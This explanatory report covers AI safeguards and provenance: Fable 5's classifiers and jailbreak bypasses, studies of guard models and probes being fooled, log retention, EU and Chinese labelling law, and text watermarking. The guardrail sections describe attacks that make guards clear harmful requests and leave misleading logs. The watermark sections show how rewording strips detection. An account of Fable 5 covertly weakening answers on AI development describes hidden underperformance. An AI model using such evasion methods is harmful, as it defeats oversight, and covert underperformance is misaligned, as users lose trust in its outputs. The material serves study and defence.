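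Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin. Someone who finds a minor jailbreak should then reach only the harmless material in the margin, not the dangerous material beyond it.

The margin was soon disputed. Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It maintained that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work, and that every other model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. CNAS (2026), a US think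 tank, described the severity of the bypass as contested, since the administration attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner".

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that, of the jailbreaks already known to the outside security firm 0DIN, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut the Fable test short, so 11 is a minimum.

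In August, Anthropic made a correction in the other direction, loosening Fable 5's biology safeguards. The model had launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. A biology flag from July may therefore show only that somebody asked about a blood test, while one from September is better evidence of a sensitive, though not necessarily malicious, request. An investigator can tell the two apart only if the log includes the classifier's version, as Easel's does.

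At launch, Anthropic used another safeguard to limit Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models, without telling the people affected. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company reversed course after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". In an update quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic promised to make these fallbacks visible and to return a reason for each refusal through its API. While the limits were hidden, a customer could have logged every request and answer without knowing that a safeguard had weakened some of the answers.

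Even a visible fallback can be hard to trace. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event and not in the answer. Evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done a task. In the current apps, each fallback answer is labelled with the model's name, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The same page warns that the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and web search results. Text that the user didn't type, and perhaps never saw, can therefore trigger a flag.

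### How other guardrails held up

Anthropic's results come from testing its own product. Two academic-style studies from 2026 used open models, which outsiders can attack with fewer restrictions. Their figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because Anthropic mostly counted human attacks that worked across many questions, while these studies used automated attacks on individual requests.

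Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly protected model, and attacked them with 100 harmful requests. Without safeguards, the main attack succeeded 74% of the time. A guard model, a separate network trained to classify requests and answers, reduced that to 3%. The next best safeguard reduced it to 65%, and the other five made no clear difference. The guard model let through 19% of a second type of attack, which had a thirtieth of the search budget, so the 3% result doesn't generalize to every type of attack.

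All seven safeguards together refused 83% of harmless test prompts, although the researchers had set each adjustable safeguard to block just 1% of an ordinary sample. A log from such a system would contain many flags, most of them probably false.

One of the ineffective safeguards was a linear probe. Given an unaltered harmful prompt and a harmless one, it would score the harmful one higher about 93% of the time, but it blocked none of the prompts altered for the attack. Anthropic, by contrast, describes its probes as harder to fool than a model's visible output. The two findings may be compatible because the setups differ. Anthropic's probe uses activations from every layer of a much larger model and monitors the answer as well as the request, and a second classifier helps with suspicious cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed's attackers could also test their prompts against the probe itself. This result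 is still a reason not to rely on a probe alone.

*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) reports similarly mixed results from retraining. Kanwat mainly studied Shieldstral, a small open guard model. When Kanwat attacked harmful items that Shieldstral had correctly flagged, the guard cleared 75% of them as safe. Retraining reduced this to between 0.8% and 1.6%, even for variants of the attack that Kanwat had left out of the training. But an automated search that could adapt to the retrained guard's scores still succeeded on 47 of 50 items. The weakness extended beyond Shieldstral, and for each of five guards Kanwat found an attack that made the guard clear at least 93% of the items it would otherwise have flagged.

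These attacks also leave a misleading record. In one of Kanwat's tests, with 75 harmful requests, the guard's median score was 0.986 without the attack and 0.016 with it. Logged scores like Easel's would not help, because the successful attacks would look safer than many innocent requests. The operator's best chance of finding them may be to run an improved guard over the text later, if it still has the text.

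### Flags across many requests

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, a February 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, found that automated attacks on classifiers like Anthropic's can succeed but set off many flags in the process, so defenders need to look for patterns across requests.

Anthropic's own research suggests how visible such a pattern can be. Some people used the free access in the red-teaming programmes for other purposes. To exclude them, Cunningham and colleagues counted only users who had more than 5% of their requests refused. The final system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, a hundredth of that threshold. Someone who sends 200 requests would receive 0.1 refusals on average at the ordinary rate, but 10 at the rate the researchers used to recognize an attacker.

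One flag among 200 requests from an account means little, because the classifiers flag some harmless requests by mistake. Ten flags are much harder to explain by chance, but they could still come from harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives were more common on chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher could be flagged week after week. A reviewer would have to read some of the flagged conversations before suspending the account or treating its owner as a suspect.

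The comparison also requires the operator to know which requests come from the same user. The travel insurer's requests all share one set of credentials, so if one policyholder attacks the assistant while thousands of others ask about luggage, the overall flag rate will hardly change. Hashed user identifiers would show that one user's requests are flagged unusually often.

The requests that the probe sends to the second stage in the 2026 design might also be a useful record. The probe may have flagged an attack that the second stage missed, so an operator that stored these requests could search them after learning of a new jailbreak. The probe sends about 110 requests to the second stage for every one the system refuses, or about 55,000 per million. That is too many for people to read, but a small enough share for a better classifier to recheck. Cunningham and colleagues don't discuss whether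 Anthropic keeps these requests.

### When a miss shortens the record

Old requests can be searched only while they are stored, and how long Anthropic keeps them depends partly on whether a classifier flagged them. Its general retention periods are listed below, but it may keep data longer if the law requires it or if it needs the data to enforce its usage policy.

| Where the conversation took place | Not flagged | Flagged as a policy violation |
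|---|---|---|
| Consumer versions of Claude | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 years |
| Claude for Work and similar products | Until the customer deletes it, then up to 30 days | The same |
| Anthropic's API | Up to 30 days | The same |

Anthropic may also keep de-identified consumer chats for up to five years if the user allows training on them, but those copies would be little use for finding an account. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the business retention periods and says that, under agreements with some API customers, Anthropic normally keeps nothing.

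Suppose an API customer tries twelve times on 1 March to get a prohibited answer. The classifiers flag the first eleven attempts as violations but miss the twelfth, which succeeds. When the harm comes to light in June, Anthropic may still have the text of the eleven failed attempts, and could keep it for most of another two years. But because the classifiers missed the twelfth, Anthropic deleted that request and its answer by 31 March under the standard schedule. Without that exchange, which was the most important part of the evidence, an investigator can establish that the customer was trying to get a prohibited answer, but not what the customer obtained.

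On a consumer plan, whether a successful attack stays on record depends more on the user. The chat remains in their history unless they delete it, which starts a 30-day deletion period. If the failed attempts were in the same chat, their flags might prevent its deletion, since Anthropic's consumer policy applies to a chat or session that its systems have flagged. The retention pages don't specify whether every request that a classifier blocks counts as a violation. If every blocked request does, the safety margin also reduces privacy, because Anthropic may keep harmless conversations for two years that it would otherwise have deleted in a month.

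Keeping everything for two years would solve the investigator's problem, but it would expose far more private text to theft and misuse. Anthropic has chosen a shorter minimum for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* announced that, from 9 June 2026, it would require 30 days' retention for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, even for customers who otherwise had zero retention. Anthropic's stated reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Staff can read the stored text only in limited cases, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. On Bedrock, the retained data stays in AWS, and the travel insurer would have to allow retention before it could use Fable 5.

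Anthropic acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that this requirement had damaged its goodwill with customers, but argued that it needed the data to study and stop jailbreaks. Thirty days gives its monitoring systems some time to catch what a classifier missed. If they connect the customer's twelve requests on 20 March, Anthropic can keep all of them as evidence of a violation, but by 10 April the twelfth may already have been deleted.

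The Stack, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic later let large customers store the monitored data in their own cloud accounts, under their own retention policies. This option, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, was announced with Claude Fable 5.1. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Anthropic still runs the detection, but its employees don't review the conversations. An investigator looking for a request that the classifiers missed would then have to ask the customer, who may already have deleted it.

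## What the law requires services to prevent, mark and record: the EU and China

Anthropic decided for itself how strictly to filter Claude's answers and, for the most part, how long to keep them. Laws in the European Union and China now settle some of these questions for companies that offer generative AI to people there.

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed some duties and added a ban. The Act puts many of its duties on the provider, which develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, which uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. If Easel operated in the EU, it would be a provider, and an advertising agency that made pictures with it would be a deployer. The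 travel insurer is probably both, since it offers its assistant to the public under its own name and also uses it in its business.

The Act treats preventing, marking and recording as separate duties:

| Duty | Systems it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent intimate imagery without consent and child sexual abuse material (Article 5) | Any system that generates or manipulates such material, under the conditions described below | 2 December 2026 |
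| Mark outputs (Article 50(2)) | Systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before 2 August |
| Keep logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26(6)) | High-risk systems only | 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

Easel would have to guard against generating certain pictures and mark nearly all its output. But these articles wouldn't require it to keep an event log, because the potential for misuse alone doesn't make an image generator high-risk.

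### The ban on intimate and child abuse imagery

The new ban covers two kinds of material. One is realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows them taking part in sexually explicit activities, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" consent. The other is child sexual abuse material as an existing EU directive defines it, except where national law provides a "without right" defence. That defence can protect police investigations and red-teaming to test whether a system complies with the ban.

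The ban applies to placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, but with different conditions. A provider breaks it if the system's intended purpose is to make such material. A provider also breaks it if two things are true together:

- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification".
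- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to reliably prevent that outcome, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to make the material. An edit to intimate imagery of adults doesn't count as manipulation if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor changes the nature of the sexual activity.

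Under the article, a provider can lawfully offer a model that is capable of producing prohibited images if the safeguards around it "reliably prevent" that output. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the lawmakers' explanations, which aren't binding on their own but help courts interpret the articles. These explanations are a little more lenient, treating safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Their examples include refusal training, guardrails on prompts, content classifiers and systems for detecting abuse. Neither text sets a maximum failure rate. OpenAI's image models let through between 1% and 1.5% of its deliberately hard test prompts, and it is unclear from the law whether a similar result for intimate imagery would be acceptable.

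The ban doesn't explicitly require logs, but a provider without any would find it hard to defend itself. It would need test results to show that its guardrails work, and it would struggle to fix a reported bypass without knowing what the user had asked. The recitals suggest that a provider which keeps control of its system, for example through a website, could track and report misuse as far as privacy law allows. They set lower expectations for a provider that has released its model openly, since it may be unable to see or change what users do.

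The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) describes the ban as a direct result of a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies automated decisions, supported the ban. Its policy brief, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), argues that sexualized deepfakes overwhelmingly affect women and discourage them from taking part in public life, and that the wording should protect legitimate uses. The final version partly does this by limiting the ban to realistic material and exempting consensual material, and the recitals add an allowance for medical emergencies.

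EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, was more critical. Its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) complains that lawmakers rushed the ban and bypassed the Act's procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices. It also points out that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU. The maximum fine for violating the ban is €35 million or 7% of global turnover (Euronews, 2026).

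### The duty to mark

Under Article 50(2), providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", according to the European Commission's *Article 50*, an official online text of the law. Providers may also take account of cost, the type of content and the state of the art.

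The EU rules also have exemptions. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, excludes source code, very short strings of characters and outputs that only machines will process. Some business and industrial systems are also exempt, as are standard edits, such as removing noise from a recording, and changes that don't substantially alter what the user supplied. It can be unclear whether an edit is exempt. The law firm Orrick's guide, *EU AI Act* (2026), lists black-and-white conversion as a standard edit in one place and as too substantial a change for the other exemption in another, and notes that the Commission's guidelines don't say how to classify overlapping cases.

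Even with the law in effect, a missing mark still does not prove that content was made without AI, because the content may be exempt or come from a provider that ignores the law.

Article 50(2) requires a mark meant for software to read. IP STARS, an intellectual property publication, asks how often ordinary people check content with a detection tool. Article 50(4) partly addresses this by requiring deployers to disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. An advertising agency that publishes a deepfake must disclose it even if Easel has already marked the file.

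However, people acting in a private capacity aren't deployers. The Commission gives the example of someone who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media for personal reasons, which falls outside the Act. If the owner of account 5120 posted the flood picture as a private person, EU law would require Easel's hidden mark but wouldn't require the owner to add a visible label. The disclosure rule also exempts text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for its publication.

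### The June 2026 Code of Practice

The law doesn't name the marking methods that providers must use. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, provides those details. According to the Code, six independent experts led the drafting, and more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments took part. Signing is voluntary. The Commission has found the Code adequate for demonstrating compliance, and its enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way and may receive more requests for information.

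The Code normally requires two layers of marking for audio, images, video, and text inside files such as PDFs: metadata with a digital signature and a secure timestamp, as in a Content Credential, and an imperceptible watermark. A single layer is enough for a system built into a closed physical product. OpenAI already puts both layers on its images.

A single layer is also enough for free-form text, such as an answer in a chat window, because there is no file to hold the metadata. Providers must watermark such text only if it is longer than 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words. According to PPC Land's *Google signs EU AI code as advertisers face 3% turnover fines*, the Code accepts lower reliability just above this threshold than for longer passages, and the threshold is expected to fall as methods improve. Many of the travel insurer's answers about cancelled flights would probably be too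 short to require a watermark.

Providers must also offer a detector, generally free of charge. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes an exception for services with fewer than a million monthly users, which may charge for unusually heavy use if their detector is expensive to run. Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society groups always get free access without volume limits. For text, a provider may restrict its detector to verified experts for now, because text detection is less reliable. A provider that retires a detector has to replace it with one that is at least as good and can still read the old marks, which might otherwise become unreadable.

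At present, a newspaper that doesn't know where a picture came from may have to try one company's detector after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors interoperable in one of four ways:

- a standard interface that sends each query to the right detector
- a publicly readable signpost in the content that indicates which detector to use
- a shared detector run by a group of signatories
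- another method that works comparably well.

### What the final Code softened

The drafts were stricter than the final Code in several places. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft, from December 2025, called for fingerprinting or logging "where necessary" to make up for the limits of metadata and watermarks. The final Code only encourages them. Logging here means storing enough information about an output to recognize it later, which needn't include the account used to request it.

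The change matters most for short text. In the first draft, the European Commission (2025) asked for advice on marking very short texts, since marking could badly damage their quality or usefulness. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explained at the draft stage that logging could help where neither metadata nor watermarks were reliable, most obviously for text. The final version exempts short text from watermarking but does not require logging instead, so a service can follow the Code and be unable to recognize a two-sentence answer as its own.

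The second draft, published in March 2026, would have made a publicly readable watermark compulsory for audio, images and video. In the final Code, a publicly readable signpost is one of the four routes to interoperability. The drafters also softened the requirements for model-level marking. For deployers, they dropped a common system for classifying content as fully AI-generated or AI-assisted, and made the EU's new icons optional. A publisher that relies on the exemption for human review has to document its procedures but not each review, so an outsider may be unable to confirm that anyone checked a particular article.

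Although other changes favoured companies, Freshfields considers the interoperability requirement stricter in the final version, partly because it now has a deadline. Companies can still depart from the two-layer model, but only if they prove that their alternative is equivalent. HSF Kramer's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content under the EU AI Act* (2026), written about the March draft, said this would require independently verified benchmarks and called it a high bar.

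The limits of current technology are a good argument for the softer approach. IPTC points out that no current method is effective, reliable, robust and interoperable all at once, so the Code asks signatories to work towards a standard that nobody can yet meet. A stricter text might also have attracted fewer companies. By 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and xAI were not among them, but they still have to obey Article 50.

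### Logs for high-risk systems

The Act's logging duties are more demanding than anything in the Code, but they cover far fewer services. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, which reproduces the law, high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. To ensure "a level of traceability" appropriate to the system's purpose, the records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let deployers monitor how it operates.

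Article 12 concerns what the system can record, while Articles 19 and 26(6) cover how long companies must keep the logs. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers (BAUER GROUP, *Record-Keeping*, a company's compliance notes).

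The six-month minimum could be too short for someone who loses a job because of an automated decision and learns only a year later that the system may have discriminated. That person could argue that a suitable period for a hiring tool is longer. But the Act doesn't say how much longer, and the employer might reply that data protection law required it to delete the records.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 because technical standards weren't ready and some countries hadn't set up enforcement authorities. Supporters of the delay can reasonably argue that companies would otherwise have built expensive logging systems without knowing what regulators would accept. EDRi thinks the Omnibus as a whole weakens the Act and encourages more industry lobbying.

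Many systems may still not be required to keep logs after the new dates, because a high-risk system already on the market will generally have to comply only if its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are insufficient where people and AI systems share the work. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over who is responsible or to poor human oversight. For example, a hiring system's log might show that it rejected a candidate and that a recruiter clicked "confirm" four seconds later, but not whether the recruiter had the authority to overrule the system or knew that doing so was part of the job.

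### China's labels and logs

China connects marks and logs more directly than the EU does. Its *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with three other government bodies.

The measures require a visible label on content from services that could confuse or mislead the public, such as those that generate realistic faces, voices or conversation. Text can have a notice at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between. Audio needs a spoken notice or a recognizable sound, and video needs a notice in its opening frame and near the player. If the service lets users download or copy the content, the file must have the visible label too.

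Article 5 also requires a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated, gives the provider's name or code, and includes a content number. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them, or a digital signature on the metadata. In both respects they require less than the EU's Code. But the content number can lead back to a particular output, as Easel's M-307 does, whereas the EU's Code requires metadata to record only whether AI generated or manipulated the content. In practice, an EU provider's signature or detector will often also reveal which service was involved.

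Social media platforms must check the metadata of uploads. If they find a hidden label, they must tell readers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected of being AI-generated. The platform then adds its own name or code and another content number to the metadata, so the file can show where it was posted as well as where it was made.

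Under Article 9, a user can ask for a copy without the visible label. The provider may agree if its user agreement makes clear that the user becomes responsible for labelling the content. The provider must then keep logs, including information about who received the copy, for at least six months. The exception covers only the visible label, so the copy must still contain the metadata.

Suppose Easel operated in China and the owner of account 5120 requested an unlabelled flood picture. If the picture appeared as news five months later, an investigator could read the content number in its metadata, and Easel would still have to hold a record of who had received it. In the seventh month, Easel might lawfully have deleted that record. If someone had stripped the metadata, the investigator would again have to compare the picture with dozens of log entries.

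A log is also a poor substitute for a label because someone who sees the unlabelled picture can't consult Easel's records. The exception therefore leaves the evidence with the company and the authorities instead of the public. The platform's metadata check is meant to fill this gap, but it works only if the metadata is still attached when the picture is uploaded.

### Two ways of dividing the evidence

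The EU has no comparable exchange. An Easel user there couldn't ask the company to leave out the machine-readable mark in return for keeping a log, and Easel's duty to mark doesn't also require it to keep logs. A high-risk system that ranks job applicants, by contrast, will need logs, but its scores may never require a mark because they are hardly synthetic text in the sense of Article 50.

China also places more duties on ordinary users. They must declare AI-generated content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so. The EU's Code relies partly on contracts. Signatories' terms and conditions must ban users from intentionally stripping metadata. Signatories must also preserve existing metadata, where feasible, when their systems transform a marked file.

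China's earlier rules on synthetic media also require services to verify their users' real identities, and its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. An investigator could therefore trace a content number to a named person, not just to an account. This also makes it easier to identify someone who has posted satire or criticism of an official, and people who expect to be identified may decide not to post.

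The EU's Code aims to keep personal data out of the marks. If sensitive details are strictly necessary or the user wants them included, the Code encourages providers to put them in a separate part of the metadata. Detectors also raise a privacy problem, since a journalist may have to upload a confidential photograph to find out whether it is genuine. Providers must therefore limit what they keep from such uploads and, where applicable, keep nothing. Because of these protections, a European investigator may establish that Easel made the flood picture but find that nobody kept the record of who asked for it.

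### What regulators can demand

National authorities will do most of the enforcement in the EU. With some exceptions, the Commission's AI Office supervises providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It also supervises AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. The travel insurer runs its assistant on another company's model, so a national authority would probably supervise it. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

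Under the amended Act, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises, copy its records and order it to explain its systems. It can also order a company to retain all data and documents needed to assess its compliance, which could include logs that the Act doesn't otherwise require. It can enforce some of these demands with daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. But it may use the information it collects under these powers only for purposes of the AI Act, so the newspaper trying to trace the flood picture couldn't rely on the Office to find the account for it.

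The Office generally has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. Outside the high-risk categories, the Act sets no general minimum for how long a company must keep its logs, so a company could have deleted them before it receives an order to retain records.

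## Text watermarks in Claude and ChatGPT

An answer in a chat window has no file to hold a signed credential, so providers that follow the EU's Code put a watermark in the wording. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. OpenAI announced its own method, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

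### How SynthID-Text picks a word

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the service picks one at random, weighted by probability. The randomness normally comes from an ordinary random number generator, but SynthID-Text derives it from a secret key and the last few tokens written. According to the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, the key and recent tokens produce a seed, the seed produces a score for each candidate token, and the selection favours candidates with good scores. The scores are pseudorandom, meaning they look random to anyone without the key, but someone with the key can recalculate them.

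Suppose the travel insurer's assistant has written "We are sorry about the" and Claude has four candidates for the next word. SynthID-Text chooses one of them in a knockout tournament. In this example the tournament has two rounds, so each word needs two scores, one per round, and each score is either 0 or 1.

| Candidate | Claude's probability | Score for round 1 | Score for round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
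| delay | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| disruption | 30% | 1 | 0 |
| inconvenience | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| trouble | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The service first draws four entrants at random, using Claude's probabilities. A likely word such as "delay" can take several places, but suppose each word takes one. In round 1, "disruption" beats "delay" 1 to 0, and "inconvenience" beats "trouble" by the same score. In round 2, "inconvenience" beats "disruption", again 1 to 0, and the assistant writes "We are sorry about the inconvenience". The service settles any tie at random. For the next token, it calculates a new seed, which also depends on "inconvenience", and holds another tournament. A working version has more rounds and uses a formula to get the same result without drawing every entrant.

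The scores depend on the preceding text, so the watermark doesn't favor "inconvenience" every time. "Delay" might win after a different opening, such as "Please accept our apologies for the". A word that Claude would almost never use is very unlikely to enter the tournament. Anthropic reports that its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability. It also cites Google DeepMind's test on live traffic to Gemini, Google's chatbot, in which users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference between watermarked and unwatermarked responses.

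In an older family of watermarks, the service sorts the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words at each step and raises the probability of the green ones, so marked text contains more green words than chance would produce. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French AI company Mistral on 2 December 2026, points out that this biases what the model writes. Much of the research on forgery concerns these green-list marks.

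With SynthID-Text and related watermarks, the same key and the same preceding words always give the same scores, so if many people send the same prompt, their answers may be less varied than they would be without the watermark. Mistral's watermark reduces this problem by choosing at random from several hidden sets of keys for each request.

### Why length matters and facts carry little signal

The detector needs the key and the passage, but not the prompt or the operator's log. It recalculates the scores for each word from the key and the preceding tokens, then averages them over the passage. In text written without the key, the scores are unrelated to the choice of words, so the average should be close to 0.5. In marked text it should be higher, because words with high scores were more likely to be chosen.

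The size of the difference depends on how much choice the model had. When two different words meet in a round, the winner has a score of 1 unless both scored 0, which happens a quarter of the time. The winner's average is therefore 0.75. When the same word takes both places, there is no real contest and the average stays at 0.5. For the first round, this gives

average score = 0.5 + 0.25 × (1 − *C*)

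where *C* is the chance that two entrants are the same word. For the insurer's four candidates, *C* is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 0.30, and the average is 0.675.

In Anthropic's example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, the next word has to be "Mathematica". If the model gives that word a probability of 99%, *C* is about 0.98 and the average is 0.505, barely distinguishable from the average for unmarked text. Code has the same problem because changing one term may break a program, although comments leave more freedom. If someone asks Claude to correct only the grammar and punctuation of a letter, the watermark can affect only the corrections, which may be too few to detect.

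For the insurer, this means the apology in an answer may carry more of the watermark than the flight number, date and compensation amount, which are the details a policyholder and an insurer would be most likely to argue about. Detecting the watermark in a posted answer therefore gives little assurance that the amount in it is the one Claude wrote.

Longer passages make detection easier because chance variation averages out. Mistral compares the principle to coin tosses secretly generated from a seed. The tosses look fair, but anyone who knows the seed can reproduce them, and a genuine coin would match a given run of 12 only about once in 4,000 attempts. Watermarked text never matches this exactly because a word with poor scores is sometimes chosen, so a detector needs many more than 12 words.

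Suppose there is one score per token, that marked text averages 0.60, and that the operator sets the threshold so that only 1% of unmarked passages exceed it. The average for unmarked text varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of tokens. The results are approximately these:

| Length of passage | Threshold needed | Marked passages detected |
|---|---|---|
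| 100 tokens | 0.616 | 37% |
| 200 tokens | 0.582 | 70% |
| 400 tokens | 0.558 | 96% |

Marked passages score 0.60 on average at every length. Short unmarked passages can easily reach 0.60 by chance, so the operator has to set the threshold higher and misses most short marked passages. At 400 tokens, unmarked text rarely scores that high by chance, so a lower threshold is safe.

### Two ways of introducing the mark

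Although Anthropic and OpenAI are both responding to the same EU rule, they have made different choices about where to apply their marks.

| | Claude | ChatGPT and Codex | OpenAI's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | A version of SynthID-Text | textGrain | textGrain |
| Where | Worldwide | EU | Worldwide |
| Default | On for supported models | On for eligible text | Off, but customers can turn it on for some models |
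| Who can use the detector | Eligible organizations and some businesses | Approved researchers and expert organizations | The same |
| Identifies the user | No | No | No |

Anthropic applies its mark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark by region. It doesn't explain why changing the sampling settings can make the mark unreliable on six older models, but one of those settings, temperature, affects the watermark directly. A low temperature gives the most likely word an even greater share of the probability, which increases *C* and reduces the tournament's effect on which word is chosen.

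Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI planned to introduce its watermark for EU users on all ChatGPT plans in the weeks after its announcement. It decided against a worldwide default, saying a regional start would let it learn from real use. It was also working with cloud partners to watermark text that its models generate on their services. OpenAI's documents don't specify which ChatGPT and Codex text is eligible.

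These choices affect what a missing mark means. Suppose a newspaper in Paris receives a long, unedited statement and both detectors find nothing. This is some evidence that a current Claude model didn't write it, but hardly any that ChatGPT didn't, because the sender might have used ChatGPT in New York, where OpenAI doesn't mark text by default. The newspaper would need to know where the sender was to interpret the result, and someone hiding a statement's origin may well lie about their location.

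Neither watermark helps identify which request produced a text or which account sent it. According to Anthropic, its watermark and key cannot be used to recover information about a user, an organization or a chat. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. In principle, a company could identify customers by giving each one a different key and checking which key matches a text. This would reduce privacy and greatly increase the number of errors. If a detector with a 1% false positive rate per key tried 1,000 customers' keys on an unmarked text, it would wrongly match about ten of them.

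Restricting the detector departs from OpenAI's practice with other media. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public tool that checks images and, since July, audio. For text, OpenAI cited the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Anthropic's list of eligible organizations includes educational ones, where a false positive could lead to an accusation of cheating.

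### What a positive result is worth

Rijo gives OpenAI's results at a target false positive rate of 1%. In writing about psychology, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and about 95% of 400-token passages. Detection was "substantially lower" where the model had less choice of words, as in mathematics. Rewording or translating a text removes most of the signal. Detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words had changed.

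The last figure is probably low, even though three quarters of the words were still the model's own, because each score depends on several consecutive tokens. In a scheme that uses the four preceding tokens, one changed word spoils its own score and the next four. If a quarter of the tokens are changed at random, a score survives only when five tokens in a row are intact, which happens about 24% of the time (0.75⁵). textGrain may use a different number of tokens, but a method of this kind will lose a larger share of its signal than the share of words changed. If the same number of changes are all in one paragraph, most of the signal in the other paragraphs survives.

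Even a good detection rate can mislead people about how far to trust a positive result. Suppose a university tests 10,000 passages, of which 500 carry the watermark. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag 95 of the 9,500 unmarked passages.

| Of 10,000 passages | At 80% detection | At 17% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Marked passages found | 400 | 85 |
| Marked passages missed | 100 | 415 |
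| Unmarked passages wrongly reported | 95 | 95 |
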